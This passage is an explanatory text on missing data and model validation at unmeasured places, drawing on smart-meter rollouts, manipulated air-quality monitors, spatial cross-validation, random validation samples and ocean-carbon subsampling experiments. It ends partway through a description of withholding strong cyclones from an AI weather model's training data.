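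Weighting works here because metered and unmetered light users draw the same power on average, which may not be true in Germany. A customer below the threshold can ask for a smart meter, and people who ask may well want a tariff with cheap hours, which rewards them for using less power in the evening. Suppose the 40 metered light users draw only 0.5 kilowatts each, while the other 760 still draw 1 kilowatt each. The true average is now 1.38 kilowatts, but the weighted estimate is 1.0. If both groups have the same annual consumption on file, that figure can't correct the error, but a record of each customer's tariff might.

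Weighting can't always fill a gap, even when measurement depends only on recorded facts. According to dena, the German Energy Agency, operators may refuse to install optional meters, for example if doing so would endanger the mandatory programme. If an operator refuses them all, light users have no chance of being in the data. Their data are still missing at random by definition, because having a meter depends only on consumption, but their weight would be one divided by a zero chance of measurement. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Guo and Nabi, 2026) therefore requires every chance of measurement to stay above some fixed positive number. An operator that fails this condition has to extrapolate from heavy users to light ones, and can't check the extrapolation against its own readings.

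By the end of June 2026, operators had equipped 26.1 percent of customers in the mandatory groups, according to Jendrischik, so selection continues within those groups. If an installer works through the list by postcode, including postcode in X probably makes the gap harmless. But if the installer starts with streets where an engineer suspects trouble, and nobody records that suspicion, the gap depends on the missing loads.

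Relying on old bills has a similar effect. A household that has just bought an electric car may still be classed as a light user, even though it is the kind of household that overloads a feeder.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

The best evidence of deliberate gaps comes from US air monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets pollution limits, but state and local governments run the monitors that show whether their own areas comply. A county that breaks a limit faces expensive controls on its factories. Each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a calendar quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it knows when high pollution is expected.

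In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes at a toll plaza leading to the George Washington Bridge, and traffic backed up for days. The closure turned out to be political revenge. An air-quality monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

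Mu and colleagues asked whether that monitor stopped more often when the air was bad. They used 21 public pollution alerts from 2007 to 2014, which local agencies issue based on their own forecasts. The monitor normally delivered data on 88 percent of scheduled days. The rate was 10.1 percentage points lower in the week around an alert, and 28.6 points lower, a drop of about a third, on the alert day and the day before.

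With only 21 alerts, this could be due to chance. To check, the researchers replaced the real alerts with 21 random dates and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of these trials produced a weekly difference as large as the real one.

They then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, covering six pollutants. It flagged 11.7 percent of them, or about 159. A test at the 5 percent level would flag about 68 by chance if no monitor responded to alerts, so a flag on a single monitor is a reason to investigate it but not proof. The excess came from monitors that recorded fewer readings around alerts, as deliberate shutdowns would cause.

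The locations are also hard to explain by chance. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the flagged monitors. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few in Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia, which also had many monitors. Monitors in counties already breaking a federal limit were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that the gaps could be innocent, with local agencies taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to catch. The measured average comes out too low whether or not anyone cheated.

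Mu and colleagues estimated the missing PM2.5 readings in two ways. The first used readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving nearer ones more weight. It explained 81.4 percent of the variation on days with data but could fill only 38.6 percent of the gaps. The second used a model that draws on satellite observations and covers every day. By both methods, the flagged monitors had more very dirty days in their gaps than in their records. On 23 percent of the missing days, the estimated level was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the limit for the annual average. For monitors without a flag, missing and recorded days looked the same.

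That last result is encouraging. Most US monitors have gaps, but for the majority the gaps seem harmless, as far as we can tell from the two estimates.

### When polluters know the schedule

Under US rules, some air pollution monitors record only one day in six, on a fixed calendar. The dates don't depend on how polluted the air is, so the missing days should be missing completely at random.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found from satellite data that the air over monitored areas was significantly worse on days when monitoring was not scheduled than on days when it was. He attributes the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially during high-pollution periods when a city risks breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

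Here pollution rises on unmonitored days because nobody is measuring, rather than the monitor stopping because pollution is high. The average of the recorded days is still too low. Choosing the monitoring dates at random would help only if polluters couldn't find them out in advance.

### Monitors that keep running

In 2016, China tried to stop manipulation by transferring its monitoring stations from city governments to six private firms chosen by the central government. Some local officials had sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they had stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

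*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened next, using hourly readings from 1,472 stations between 2015 and 2018. City governments couldn't pay the firms for running the national stations, but they could give them other work. After the reform, the probability that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Once a city had signed a contract, its stations reported less pollution. The drop was 6 percent for PM2.5, according to slides from a conference talk on the study. Satellite estimates of pollution within 10 kilometres of the stations didn't change.

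In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the researchers estimate the damage at 65 to 130 percent of the improvement that the reform had brought in those cities. The satellite data are much less precise than readings from a working ground station, but imprecision alone wouldn't make ground readings fall just after a contract while the satellite estimates stayed level.

These stations never stopped reporting, so R is 1 for all of them in the data set, even though the true values are missing and lower ones were recorded in their place. An analyst looking for suspicious gaps would find none, and would need a second source of measurements to notice the problem.

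### Why the readings can't settle the question

It would be convenient to test whether the gaps are missing at random. The example with 1,000 feeders shows why the readings alone don't allow it. Here are two possible grids:

| | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Metered feeders over the limit | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Unmetered feeders over the limit | 16 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of feeders over the limit that have a meter | 4 of 20, or 20 percent | 4 of 84, or 4.8 percent |
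| Share of feeders within the limit that have a meter | 196 of 980, or 20 percent | 196 of 916, or 21.4 percent |

In grid A, whether a feeder has a meter is unrelated to whether it exceeds the limit, while in grid B, feeders over the limit are much less likely to have one. The operator's records are identical for both grids. Recording more about each feeder doesn't remove the problem, because either pattern is still possible within every group of feeders whose recorded characteristics are the same.

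In *Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Bhattacharya, Nabi and colleagues (2019) state as a general condition that the observed data determine the full distribution if and only if they determine the chance that a record is complete, given the true values. When a value affects its own chance of going missing, as in grid B, the data don't determine the chance of a complete record unless the analyst adds an assumption.

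### Assumptions that allow a test or a correction

Some assumptions about missing data can be tested when several quantities go missing at different times. Analysts draw these assumptions as a graph. An arrow from one item to another means that the first may influence the second, and no arrow means the analysts assume it doesn't.

Suppose a transformer reports whether its load is high, a house reports whether its voltage is low, and either message can get lost. An engineer assumes that the transformer's message gets lost purely by chance, and that the probability of losing the house's message can depend only on whether the transformer's message arrived and what it contained.

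*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) analyses a graph with this structure. The engineer's model has seven adjustable numbers, but it takes eight to describe every pattern the records could show, so some patterns would contradict the model. The test weights each house message that arrived by one over its chance of arriving, then checks whether the transformer's message was lost more often when the house's voltage was low. If it was, the model is wrong.

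But no data could contradict, on its own, the model's claim that low voltage at a house doesn't stop its transmitter. Nabi and Bhattacharya note that this kind of claim is often untestable, and it's the one an operator would most like to check. The graphs also don't allow an arrow from whether a value is measured to the value itself, so they don't cover the cities in Zou's study, where the measurement schedule changed the pollution.

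Another kind of test needs an instrumental variable. Duan and colleagues use one that is related to the missing value but doesn't directly affect whether that value goes missing. For household load, this could be outdoor temperature. Cold weather raises the load of houses with heat pumps, and we might assume that it doesn't affect the meter's transmitter. If readings then go missing more often on cold evenings, and nothing else on record explains it, the load itself must be the reason.

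Duan and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test by estimating the same quantity twice. One estimate is correct only if the data are missing at random. The other uses the instrument and is correct either way, so a large difference between the two is evidence against missing at random. However, the test is only as reliable as the instrument. If cold weather also drains the transmitter's battery, the test may wrongly suggest that the load caused gaps that the weather caused directly.

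An assumption about the gaps can also make a correction possible. If the Jersey City monitor's shutdowns had depended only on whether there was an alert, weighting the readings would correct its average. The monitor recorded on about 59 percent of alert days, so each alert-day reading would count 1.7 times, and each ordinary-day reading 1.1 times. This weighting would probably not be enough, because the recording rate began to fall days before the alerts. The agency may have been acting on its detailed forecasts, so the worst alert days may be missing more often than the mild ones.

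### Bounds instead of a single answer

An analyst who wants to assume nothing about the gaps can report every answer that fits the data. For the 1,000 feeders, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall share lies between 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 percent and 0.4 + 80 = 80.4 percent, which means that between 4 and 804 feeders break the limit. The width of the range, here 80 percentage points, always equals the share of missing values. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Manski has developed it since 1989.

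One objection is that nobody can plan a grid with a range like that. The statistician William Cochran came to a similar view about surveys. In 1954, he and two colleagues suggested calculating the worst possible error when some people hadn't answered, but by 1977 he had decided that the results were too large to be useful.

Cochran was right that an operator can't act on such a range. But only an assumption narrows it to the single figure of 2 percent, and the bounds show how much the answer depends on that assumption. Manski advises starting with the full range and adding assumptions one at a time, stating each. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

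| Assumption about the 800 unmetered feeders | Share of all feeders over the limit | Number of feeders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 80.4 percent | 4 to 804 |
| 500 of them cannot break the limit | 0.4 to 30.4 percent | 4 to 304 |
| Their rate is at most five times the metered rate | 0.4 to 8.4 percent | 4 to 84 |
| Their rate is no higher than the metered rate | 0.4 to 2 percent | 4 to 20 |
| Their rate equals the metered rate | 2 percent | 20 |

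These assumptions need different kinds of support. An engineer can check the 500 feeders from cable data and fuse ratings, without any readings. The factor of five is a judgement, and someone who disagrees can use ten instead, which gives an upper limit of 16.4 percent. The assumption that unmetered feeders are no worse is plausible if the operator metered its riskiest feeders first, as the German rule partly encourages. It fails if new car chargers have since appeared on streets that used to have low demand.

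Combining bounds from several places can also narrow them. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40 and 70, 20 and 60, and 50 and 100 percent. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50 and 60 percent, and the narrowest of the three ranges does not affect this result.

Grid operators could do the same. Suppose a neighbouring operator meters 90 percent of its feeders and finds 3 percent of those over the limit, so its overall share is between 2.7 and 12.7 percent. A third operator meters 60 percent of its feeders and finds 10 percent of those over the limit, so its overall share is between 6 and 46 percent. If all three grids have the same overall share, it lies between 6 and 12.7 percent, and the first operator's estimate of 2 percent is too low by at least a factor of three.

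The data can sometimes refute this kind of assumption. If the third operator had found 25 percent of its metered feeders over the limit, its range would be 15 to 55 percent, which doesn't overlap with its neighbour's. Then the three grids could not have the same share, however many unmetered feeders were over the limit.

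## Why held-out validation misses errors at unmeasured places

An operator that knows little about its unmetered feeders may still hope that its model gets them right, and that testing the model will confirm this. Held-out validation, the usual test, can't do that. The argument has three premises:

1. The held-out readings come from the same instruments as the training readings.
2. A test estimates a model's error only for the population of cases it samples.
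3. The operator will use the model at places that have no instrument.

Held-out data come only from measured places, so validation gives no information about the model's error at unmeasured places unless the model errs in the same way at both.

Suppose instruments cover 20 percent of places, and the model's average error is 1 volt at those places and 5 volts everywhere else. The average over all places is

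0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 volts

but validation gives 1 volt. Another year of readings from the same instruments would make the 1 more precise and leave the 5 unknown. With the root-mean-square error the gap is slightly wider: √(0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 5²) is about 4.5 volts.

Held-out validation is reliable for unmeasured places only if the model's errors are similar at measured and unmeasured places, but places that look alike can have different errors. Two streets may have the same cable, number of houses and annual bills, yet the model may be wrong about only one of them because of an unregistered car charger.

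The third premise is sometimes false. An operator that forecasts tomorrow's load at a metered transformer tests and uses the model at the same place, so held-out days are a reasonable test as long as customers' habits don't change. But an operator that wants to estimate voltages at unmetered houses can't rely on held-out days.

### Four ways to hold readings out

Developers can weaken the first premise by choosing carefully what to hold out. Many use cross-validation, in which they divide the readings into groups, train on all groups but one, test on the remaining group, and repeat until they have tested on every group. The results depend on how they form the groups.

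| Groups | A low error shows that the model can | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random readings | fill gaps in the records of existing instruments | later periods and other places |
| Periods of time | predict later readings from the same instruments | other places |
| Spatial blocks | predict for an area some way from the training instruments | kinds of place with no instrument |
| Whole sensors | predict at one more site of the same network | kinds of place with no instrument |

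Holding out random readings is usually the easiest test. If the 14:15 reading is held out but those at 14:00 and 14:30 are in the training data, a model that interpolates between them will do well without having learned anything about the grid.

A study of air pollution in London shows how much a model's errors can grow at a new place. In *Leveraging Remote Traffic Data for Local Air Pollutant Estimation*, Legaria-Santiago, Arguelles and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate nitrogen dioxide at a monitoring station on Marylebone Road, using six set-ups with different inputs, such as weather, traffic and readings from nearby stations. On the last sixth of a record of almost six months, the root-mean-square errors were 6.4 to 9.7 micrograms per cubic metre. The researchers then applied the same models to two other busy roads whose stations had supplied no training data. The errors were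 10.6 to 13.6 at Euston Road and 13.3 to 15.6 at Oxford Street. The record used for these two roads was about two weeks shorter, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

They also trained local models at both roads. At Euston Road, the Marylebone Road model beat the local one in five of the six set-ups, by up to 31 percent. At Oxford Street, it was 37 to 62 percent worse than the local one in all six. A developer who tested only at Euston Road would have concluded that the model works well on other roads, and one who tested only at Oxford Street would have concluded the opposite.

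### What a handful of stations can test

Many cities have only a few accurate air-quality stations, so developers who hold out whole stations for validation have very few test cases. Thulliez and Coron (2025), in *Using low-cost sensors to improve NO2 concentration maps derived from physico-chemical models*, worked with four such stations in Rouen, France. They corrected SIRANE, a street-level pollution model, once with the four stations alone and once with ten low-cost sensors added.

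On held-out hours at the four stations, both corrections reduced the error by 23 percent, from 19.6 to 15.1 micrograms, so this test showed no benefit from adding the low-cost sensors. Thulliez and Coron then left out each station in turn. At the left-out stations, SIRANE alone had an error of 18.6 micrograms. The correction from stations alone reduced this by only 8 percent, to 17.2, and the correction with low-cost sensors by only 12 percent, to 16.3.

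The correction depends on the road area, green space and elevation around each point, which don't change from hour to hour. With one station left out, Thulliez and Coron had three stations from which to estimate three coefficients, which they say explains the poor result without low-cost sensors. The formula also contains a constant, so three stations alone can't determine all four unknowns. Four stations are exactly enough, but the correction can then fit each station separately, and testing on held-out hours at those stations can't reveal a wrong rule for roads or elevation.

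*Debiasing physico-chemical models in air quality monitoring* (Auder, Coron and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Grenoble that left out each of six stations in turn, with January data for training and February data for testing. One version of the method used only the reference stations. Another first corrected the low-cost sensors, then treated them as reference stations too.

| Station left out | Reference stations only | Low-cost sensors treated as stations |
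|---|---|---|
| Grenoble Boulevards | 17.3 | 44.7 |
| Grenoble Rocade | 18.8 | 38.7 |
| Grenoble Caserne | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Fontaine les Balmes | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Grenoble Frênes | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Saint-Martin d'Hères | 18.7 | 19.3 |

Auder and colleagues trace the two very large errors to 11 in the morning, when the readings from a nearby low-cost sensor were almost entirely noise. With all six stations, the average errors of the two versions are 18.4 and 26.8. If Grenoble had never built the first two stations, the averages would have been 18.6 and 19.3, and the two versions would have seemed about equally good.

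The test used hundreds of hourly readings per station, but from only six places. If a model fails in a fifth of a city, there is a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) that six randomly placed stations would all miss the bad areas. With three stations, the chance is 51 percent.

Auder and colleagues call their test conservative because leaving out one of six stations weakens an already sparse network. They are right that a model trained on all six should do better. But the test also has a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. For each missing station, they used the correction from the nearest station of the same type, such as traffic or urban, so the test leaves out places whose type has no station.

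Having more sensors to leave out doesn't always reveal errors at unmeasured places. Idir, Orfila and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping urban air quality using mobile and fixed low cost sensors*, compared ten models of particle pollution in Nantes, trained on more than 130,000 readings from low-cost sensors on vans and at fixed points. The correlation between the models' estimates and the readings was 0.76 to 0.86 when they left out one sensor at a time, but only 0.05 to 0.45 when they tested the same models against five reference stations. One of the models, a generalized additive model, had a typical error in the first test but by far the largest of the ten in the second.

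Sensor error probably explains part of this gap. Leaving out a sensor tests the model at a different place but with the same type of instrument, so the held-out readings can share the faults of the training data. For example, a low-cost sensor that drifts in damp weather will agree with a model trained on other sensors that drift in the same way. Some of the fixed sensors also stood close together, which made them easy to predict from one another.

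Leaving out whole sensors is enough to validate a model if there are many sensors, they are accurate, and their sites were chosen at random. It can also be enough if the model will only be used at sites like the existing ones, for example to predict readings from the next fifty meters an operator installs under the same placement rule.

### The dispute over biomass maps

Ecologists have argued about these tests for years, because they often train models on a few thousand field plots and then map a continent. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites two studies in which R² depended on the test. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. For maps of forest biomass in central Africa, studied by Ploton and colleagues (2020), it varied between 0.14 and 0.53. Ludwig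 and colleagues (2023) studied two global maps. For the abundance of nematodes, which are tiny worms, R² was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones. For a leaf trait, it was 0.62 with random splits and 0.30 with spatial ones.

Ploton and colleagues blamed the missed errors on splitting plots randomly into training and test sets. Nearby plots tend to have similar forests, so a randomly chosen test plot often closely resembles a plot in the training data. They wanted test plots far enough from the training plots to be independent of them.

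Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. If the plots are spread evenly over a region, most of the map lies close to a plot, so a test that requires predicting from distant plots is harder than the real task. In their simulation, spatial splits severely overestimated the error in such cases. They recommended testing on a random sample of the mapped area, with random splits as a possible fallback.

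But Wadoux and colleagues also found that random splits make a map look much too accurate when the plots are clustered, as Ploton and colleagues had warned. The two groups' results are compatible, because random splits suit evenly spread plots and spatial splits suit predictions for a new region. Most real maps are somewhere between these two cases.

In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues proposed matching the test to the area the model has to predict. The developer measures the distance from every point on the map to the nearest training plot, then groups the plots so that the distances from held-out plots to the nearest plot still in training have a similar spread. If half the map is more than 20 kilometres from any plot, about half the held-out plots should be more than 20 kilometres from the nearest plot still in training.

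They tried this on simulated Amazon biomass, where they knew the true value everywhere, using four layouts of plots and 100 repetitions. The matched splits gave reliable error estimates when the plots were random, unevenly spread or clustered. In the fourth layout, where all the plots lay in one region and the model had to predict another, even the matched and spatial splits made the map look too accurate.

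That last result is the most relevant to a distribution grid, because a developer can hold out neighbouring measurements to imitate the distance to an unmeasured place, but can't imitate conditions that occur nowhere in the data. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore advise limiting both the map and its stated error to the area of applicability, where the inputs resemble the training data.

### Weighting the test cases

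Developers can also keep an ordinary test and change how much each result counts. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, estimate the error over the whole map as

Σ wᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the error in test case i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. They sort the cases into classes by environment and by distance to the nearest training reading, then choose weights that give each class the same share in the test as on the map.

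Suppose 90 of 100 test readings come from busy streets, where the average error is 2, and 10 from quiet streets, where it is 6. The average error over the test readings is 2.4. If busy streets make up only 30 percent of the map and quiet streets the rest, the average weighted by share of the map is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8.

Now suppose a fifth of the map is parkland and no station stands in a park. Weighting can't solve this, just as it couldn't correct for customers who had no chance of getting a smart meter. The calculation would work again if the developer put parks and quiet streets in one class, but that assumes the model errs equally in both. Brenning and Suesse state that the test cases have to cover every kind of prediction the model will make. To help meet this condition, they generate extra test cases by leaving out a reading together with all others within a chosen radius. This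 adds test cases that are far from any remaining reading, but still none in parks.

Weighting can also lower a model's estimated error. In a case study of nitrogen dioxide across Germany, Brenning and Suesse found that standard cross-validation can overestimate the error because the monitoring stations don't represent the country evenly. One possible reason is that many stations are near busy roads, where pollution varies most and is hardest to predict.

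### Checks that need no new readings

Physical laws can expose some errors at places without an instrument. On the four-house feeder, the two meters and the cable data limit the voltage drop at house 4 to between 5.5 and 10.5 percent. We can therefore tell that a model's prediction of 12 percent is wrong without measuring anything at house 4.

A consistency check can prove a model wrong, but passing it is weak evidence of accuracy, because very different models can obey the same laws, like the fast-flow and slow-flow models of the river. Passing is no evidence at all if the developers built the law into the model, because every output will then satisfy it.

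Checking whether several trained models agree can also miss these errors, because the models may share them. Dell and Rambachan (2026) consider this check in *The Measurement Revolution?* for economists who use AI models to turn texts and images into data. They warn that leading models tend to make the same mistakes because they have similar designs and overlapping training data. Grid models trained on the same two smart meters have the same weakness. If those meters are at houses without car chargers, the models may all overestimate the voltage at a house that has one.

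### A random validation sample

Dell and Rambachan call random validation samples the "gold standard" for this kind of problem. In their setting, a researcher draws some documents at random, labels them carefully by hand, and compares those labels with the model's. The equivalent for an operator is to measure places drawn at random from the whole grid.

This removes the cause of the problem, because the test then samples from all the places where the operator will use the model. In the example at the start of this section, a random sample of 50 places would contain about 10 with an error of 1 volt and 40 with an error of 5 volts, so its average error would be close to the true average of 4.2 volts.

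The same sample can correct the model's overall result:

corrected average = average prediction for all places + average of (measured − predicted) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts an average worst-case voltage drop of 5 percent across 1,000 feeders. The operator puts temporary meters on 50 randomly chosen feeders and finds that the measured drops are on average 1.2 percentage points larger than predicted. The corrected average is 6.2 percent, and the operator can calculate it without knowing why the model was wrong. Dell and Rambachan stress that the model's predictions can be arbitrarily bad without biasing the corrected figure, although a bad model widens the margin of error.

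An operator can sample suspicious streets at a higher rate and correct for this with inverse probability weighting, as long as every place has a known, nonzero chance of selection. But if a fifth of the chosen households refuse to let a technician in, those places remain unmeasured, possibly for reasons related to their loads.

Even a perfect random sample has limits:

- It corrects the average over the grid, not the voltage at a particular house.
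- It covers only the period of the measurements, so a check in July can't reveal errors on January evenings.
- It needs accurate instruments. Dell and Rambachan note that validation data with arbitrary errors can't correct a model with arbitrary errors.

The main objection is that a random sample may be impossible where it would be most useful. Dell and Rambachan acknowledge that regions often lack data precisely because they are remote, poor or at war. The objection is weaker for a distribution grid because a technician can reach almost any street, though temporary meters cost money and some customers will refuse them.

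### When a random sample is impossible

Without a random sample, an operator can use measurements from somewhere else, but it has to assume that something about the model is the same in both places. Dell and Rambachan describe two such assumptions, which can give very different answers from the same data.

Suppose a model flags feeders that are likely to exceed the voltage limit. In a fully metered district with 100 feeders, 20 exceed the limit. The model flags 16 of these and 8 of the 80 that are within the limit. In an unmetered district with 100 feeders, it flags 45. How many of the feeders in the unmetered district exceed the limit?

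Under outcome stability, the share of flagged feeders that are over the limit is the same in both districts, and so is the share of unflagged feeders that are over it. In the metered district, 16 of the 24 flagged feeders were over the limit, as were 4 of the 76 unflagged ones. Applying these rates to the other district's 45 flagged and 55 unflagged feeders gives about 33 over the limit.

Under measurement stability, the model's error rates are the same in both districts. It flags 80 percent of the feeders over the limit and 10 percent of the others. If n feeders are over the limit, then 0.8n + 0.1 × (100 − n) = 45, so n is 50.

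Dell and Rambachan suggest choosing between measurement stability and outcome stability based on how the prediction arises. Measurement stability is plausible when the thing of interest physically produces the signal, as when burning crops produce smoke that a satellite detects. Outcome stability may fit better when someone built the score to forecast the outcome, such as a poverty score from phone records. Both assumptions could fail for the feeders. If the unmetered district has many car chargers missing from the operator's records, the model will miss more of the overloaded feeders, and an unflagged feeder will be more likely to be over the limit.

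An operator with no comparable district can still calculate how large an error at unmeasured places would change its decision. Suppose it can accept an average error of 3 volts, and validation gives 1 volt for the 20 percent of places with instruments. If u is the average error at the other places, solving 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u = 3 gives u = 3.5, so the model is good enough if its error there is less than 3.5 times the validation error. In London, the error at Oxford Street was 1.6 to 2.1 times the error at Marylebone Road. This is somewhat reassuring, but both are busy roads in the centre of the same city, and an unmetered feeder may differ much more from the metered ones.

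## Experiments that hide a known truth

Nobody can compare a model's output with the truth at a place that has no instrument. In a computer simulation, however, every value is available. A subsampling experiment hides most of a simulated system and checks how well a model reconstructs the hidden part. It has four steps:

1. Run a simulation and save the values at every place and time.
2. Keep only the values at places and times where a real instrument took a reading.
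3. Train the reconstruction method on those values, just as on real readings.
4. Compare the result with the full simulation, including all the hidden places.

Suppose the carbon dioxide level in a simulated patch of sea is 340 units in summer and 380 in winter, so the yearly average is 360. Ships avoid rough winter seas, so four out of five readings come from summer, and the readings average 348. If a developer holds out a random fifth of them for testing, those also average about 348, and the test does not reveal an error. The full simulation shows that the estimated yearly average is 12 units too low.

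This only works if the second step copies the real sampling closely. *REACT* (2026), which reconstructs the chemistry of the sea surface, takes its simulated readings mainly from grid cells that have real readings. But at each time step it draws evenly from those cells, so a cell that ships have visited only in summer can also supply winter readings. That makes the test easier than the real task. The experiment also assumes that the simulation resembles the real system in whatever makes the hidden places different from the sampled ones.

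### Ships and the ocean's carbon

The ocean takes up about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The uptake at any point depends on the partial pressure of carbon dioxide, or pCO₂, in the water and in the air:

uptake = k × K₀ × (pCO₂ in air − pCO₂ in water)

Here K₀ is the solubility of the gas, and k is the speed at which it crosses the surface, which rises with the square of the wind speed. Ships have taken tens of millions of pCO₂ readings, but these fill only about 2 percent of the cells in monthly one-degree maps since 1990.

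Scientists estimate the total uptake in two ways. Ocean models simulate the currents, chemistry and plankton, while data products start from the ship readings and use statistics to fill in the other 98 percent of the map. From 2000 to 2018, annual uptake rose by 0.41 billion tonnes of carbon per decade in the average ocean model, but by 0.69 billion in the average data product.

Hauck, Nissen and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse observations induce large biases*, tested how much of this disagreement could come from gaps in the readings. They treated the output of one ocean model as the truth and sampled it first where and when real ships had measured, then at 1,000 evenly spread sites. Two methods then used each sample to reconstruct the whole ocean except the Arctic. MPI-SOM-FFN groups parts of the ocean with similar conditions and trains a neural network to calculate pCO₂ from temperature,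 salinity and other variables. CarboScope combines regression with a model of how carbon enters and leaves the surface layer.

| Billion tonnes of carbon a year | Truth | Neural network, ships | Neural network, even sites | CarboScope, ships | CarboScope, even sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean uptake, 2009–2018 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.39 |
| Rise per decade, 2000–2018 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
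| Rise per decade, Southern Ocean | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The methods overestimated mean global uptake by 9 to 12 percent with ship sampling and were off by 2 to 9 percent with even sampling. In the Southern Ocean, the bias fell from 14–26 percent with ship sampling to 5–17 percent with even sampling.

The even sites did this with slightly fewer readings, filling 2.4 percent of the map's cells, while ships filled 2.6 percent between 2000 and 2018. So the global improvement came from the location and timing of the readings, not their number. In the Southern Ocean, the even sites also had more readings, filling 2.7 percent of the cells there, while the ships filled only 1.4 percent.

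### Why the trend was wrong, and what better sampling left

Errors in the trend were much larger than errors in the mean. With ship sampling, the neural network overestimated the rise in uptake by 35 percent globally and 130 percent in the Southern Ocean. CarboScope overestimated it by 20 percent globally and 50 percent in the Southern Ocean.

Hauck and colleagues trace the network's error to the values that ships sampled. After 2000, the ships' readings contained too many low pCO₂ values, especially in the Southern Ocean, where ships go mostly in summer. Between 2002 and 2008, the network's average error there grew from almost zero to an underestimate of about 8 microatmospheres. Water with a lower pCO₂ takes up more carbon dioxide, so a growing underestimate of pCO₂ looks like growing uptake. Hauck and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent recovery of the Southern Ocean's uptake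 since 2000 is an artefact of the sampling.

CarboScope had a smaller error with the same readings. According to the researchers, this is because a neural network can reproduce only patterns in its training data, while CarboScope also uses a description of the processes in the water. In this case, built-in physics helped with skewed data.

Even with 1,000 sites, the network overestimated the Southern Ocean's uptake by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. This is probably because the method minimizes the overall mismatch in pCO₂, and errors that cancel in pCO₂ don't necessarily cancel in uptake. If the estimate is 4 units too low in a windy region and 4 units too high in a calm region of the same size, the average error is zero. But if gas crosses the surface three times as fast in the windy region, the uptake error there is three times as large as in the calm region, and most of it remains in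 the total.

A third error comes from the formula for k, so more readings of pCO₂ would not reduce it. For the comparisons so far, the researchers calculated the uptake with the simulation's own value of k. When they used each method's usual formula instead, they found a further discrepancy of about 0.4 billion tonnes a year, or 15 percent.

### What later ocean studies changed

*SOCOMv2* (Roobaert, Ford and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more data products and several ocean simulations. Single products could be far too high or far too low, both in the mean and in the trend, but their average was only slightly too high. Sparse sampling therefore can't fully explain the gap between the products and the ocean models, which averaged about 0.49 billion tonnes a year from 2014 to 2023. Hauck and colleagues' suggestion that overestimated trends in the products explain much of this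 gap now looks too strong.

The choice of methods probably accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. On real readings, MPI-SOM-FFN gives a rise of 0.95 billion tonnes per decade, the highest of the seven products in Hauck and colleagues' comparison, so a test of that method is a poor guide to the average product.

Most subsampling experiments take their readings from monthly averages, so a ship passing through a cell on one calm afternoon receives the correct value for the whole month. Nissen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Southern Ocean pCO2 sampling error with synthetic observations*, found an error that this method can't detect. They used an ocean model that recorded values every four hours, and matched each real reading in the open Southern Ocean with a simulated one taken within two hours of the same time, though sometimes up to 250 kilometres away.

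In the cells that ships had visited, the sampled pCO₂ averaged 14.1 microatmospheres below the true monthly value. The error was 4.3 in summer and 25.3 in winter, mainly because few readings came from periods of high wind. Adding the floats that now drift through the Southern Ocean reduced the winter error to 17.9 but the yearly average only to 13.5.

These errors are present in the cells with data before any model fills the gaps. A data product trained on those cells would start from values that are too low and, if nothing else compensated, overestimate the uptake. The exact size of the errors is uncertain because the figures come from a single ocean model, but Nissen and colleagues find them larger than other known sources of error in the gridded data, such as measurement error.

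### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can also hide a condition instead of a place. They remove every example of one type of event from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on the removed examples. Because these records are real, the test needs no simulated truth, but there must be enough of them to test the model on.

The clearest example is Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the global weather in six-hour steps. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers prepared five training sets for 1979 to 2015:

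- the full record
- the record without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- a control of the same size, from which they removed other moments at random
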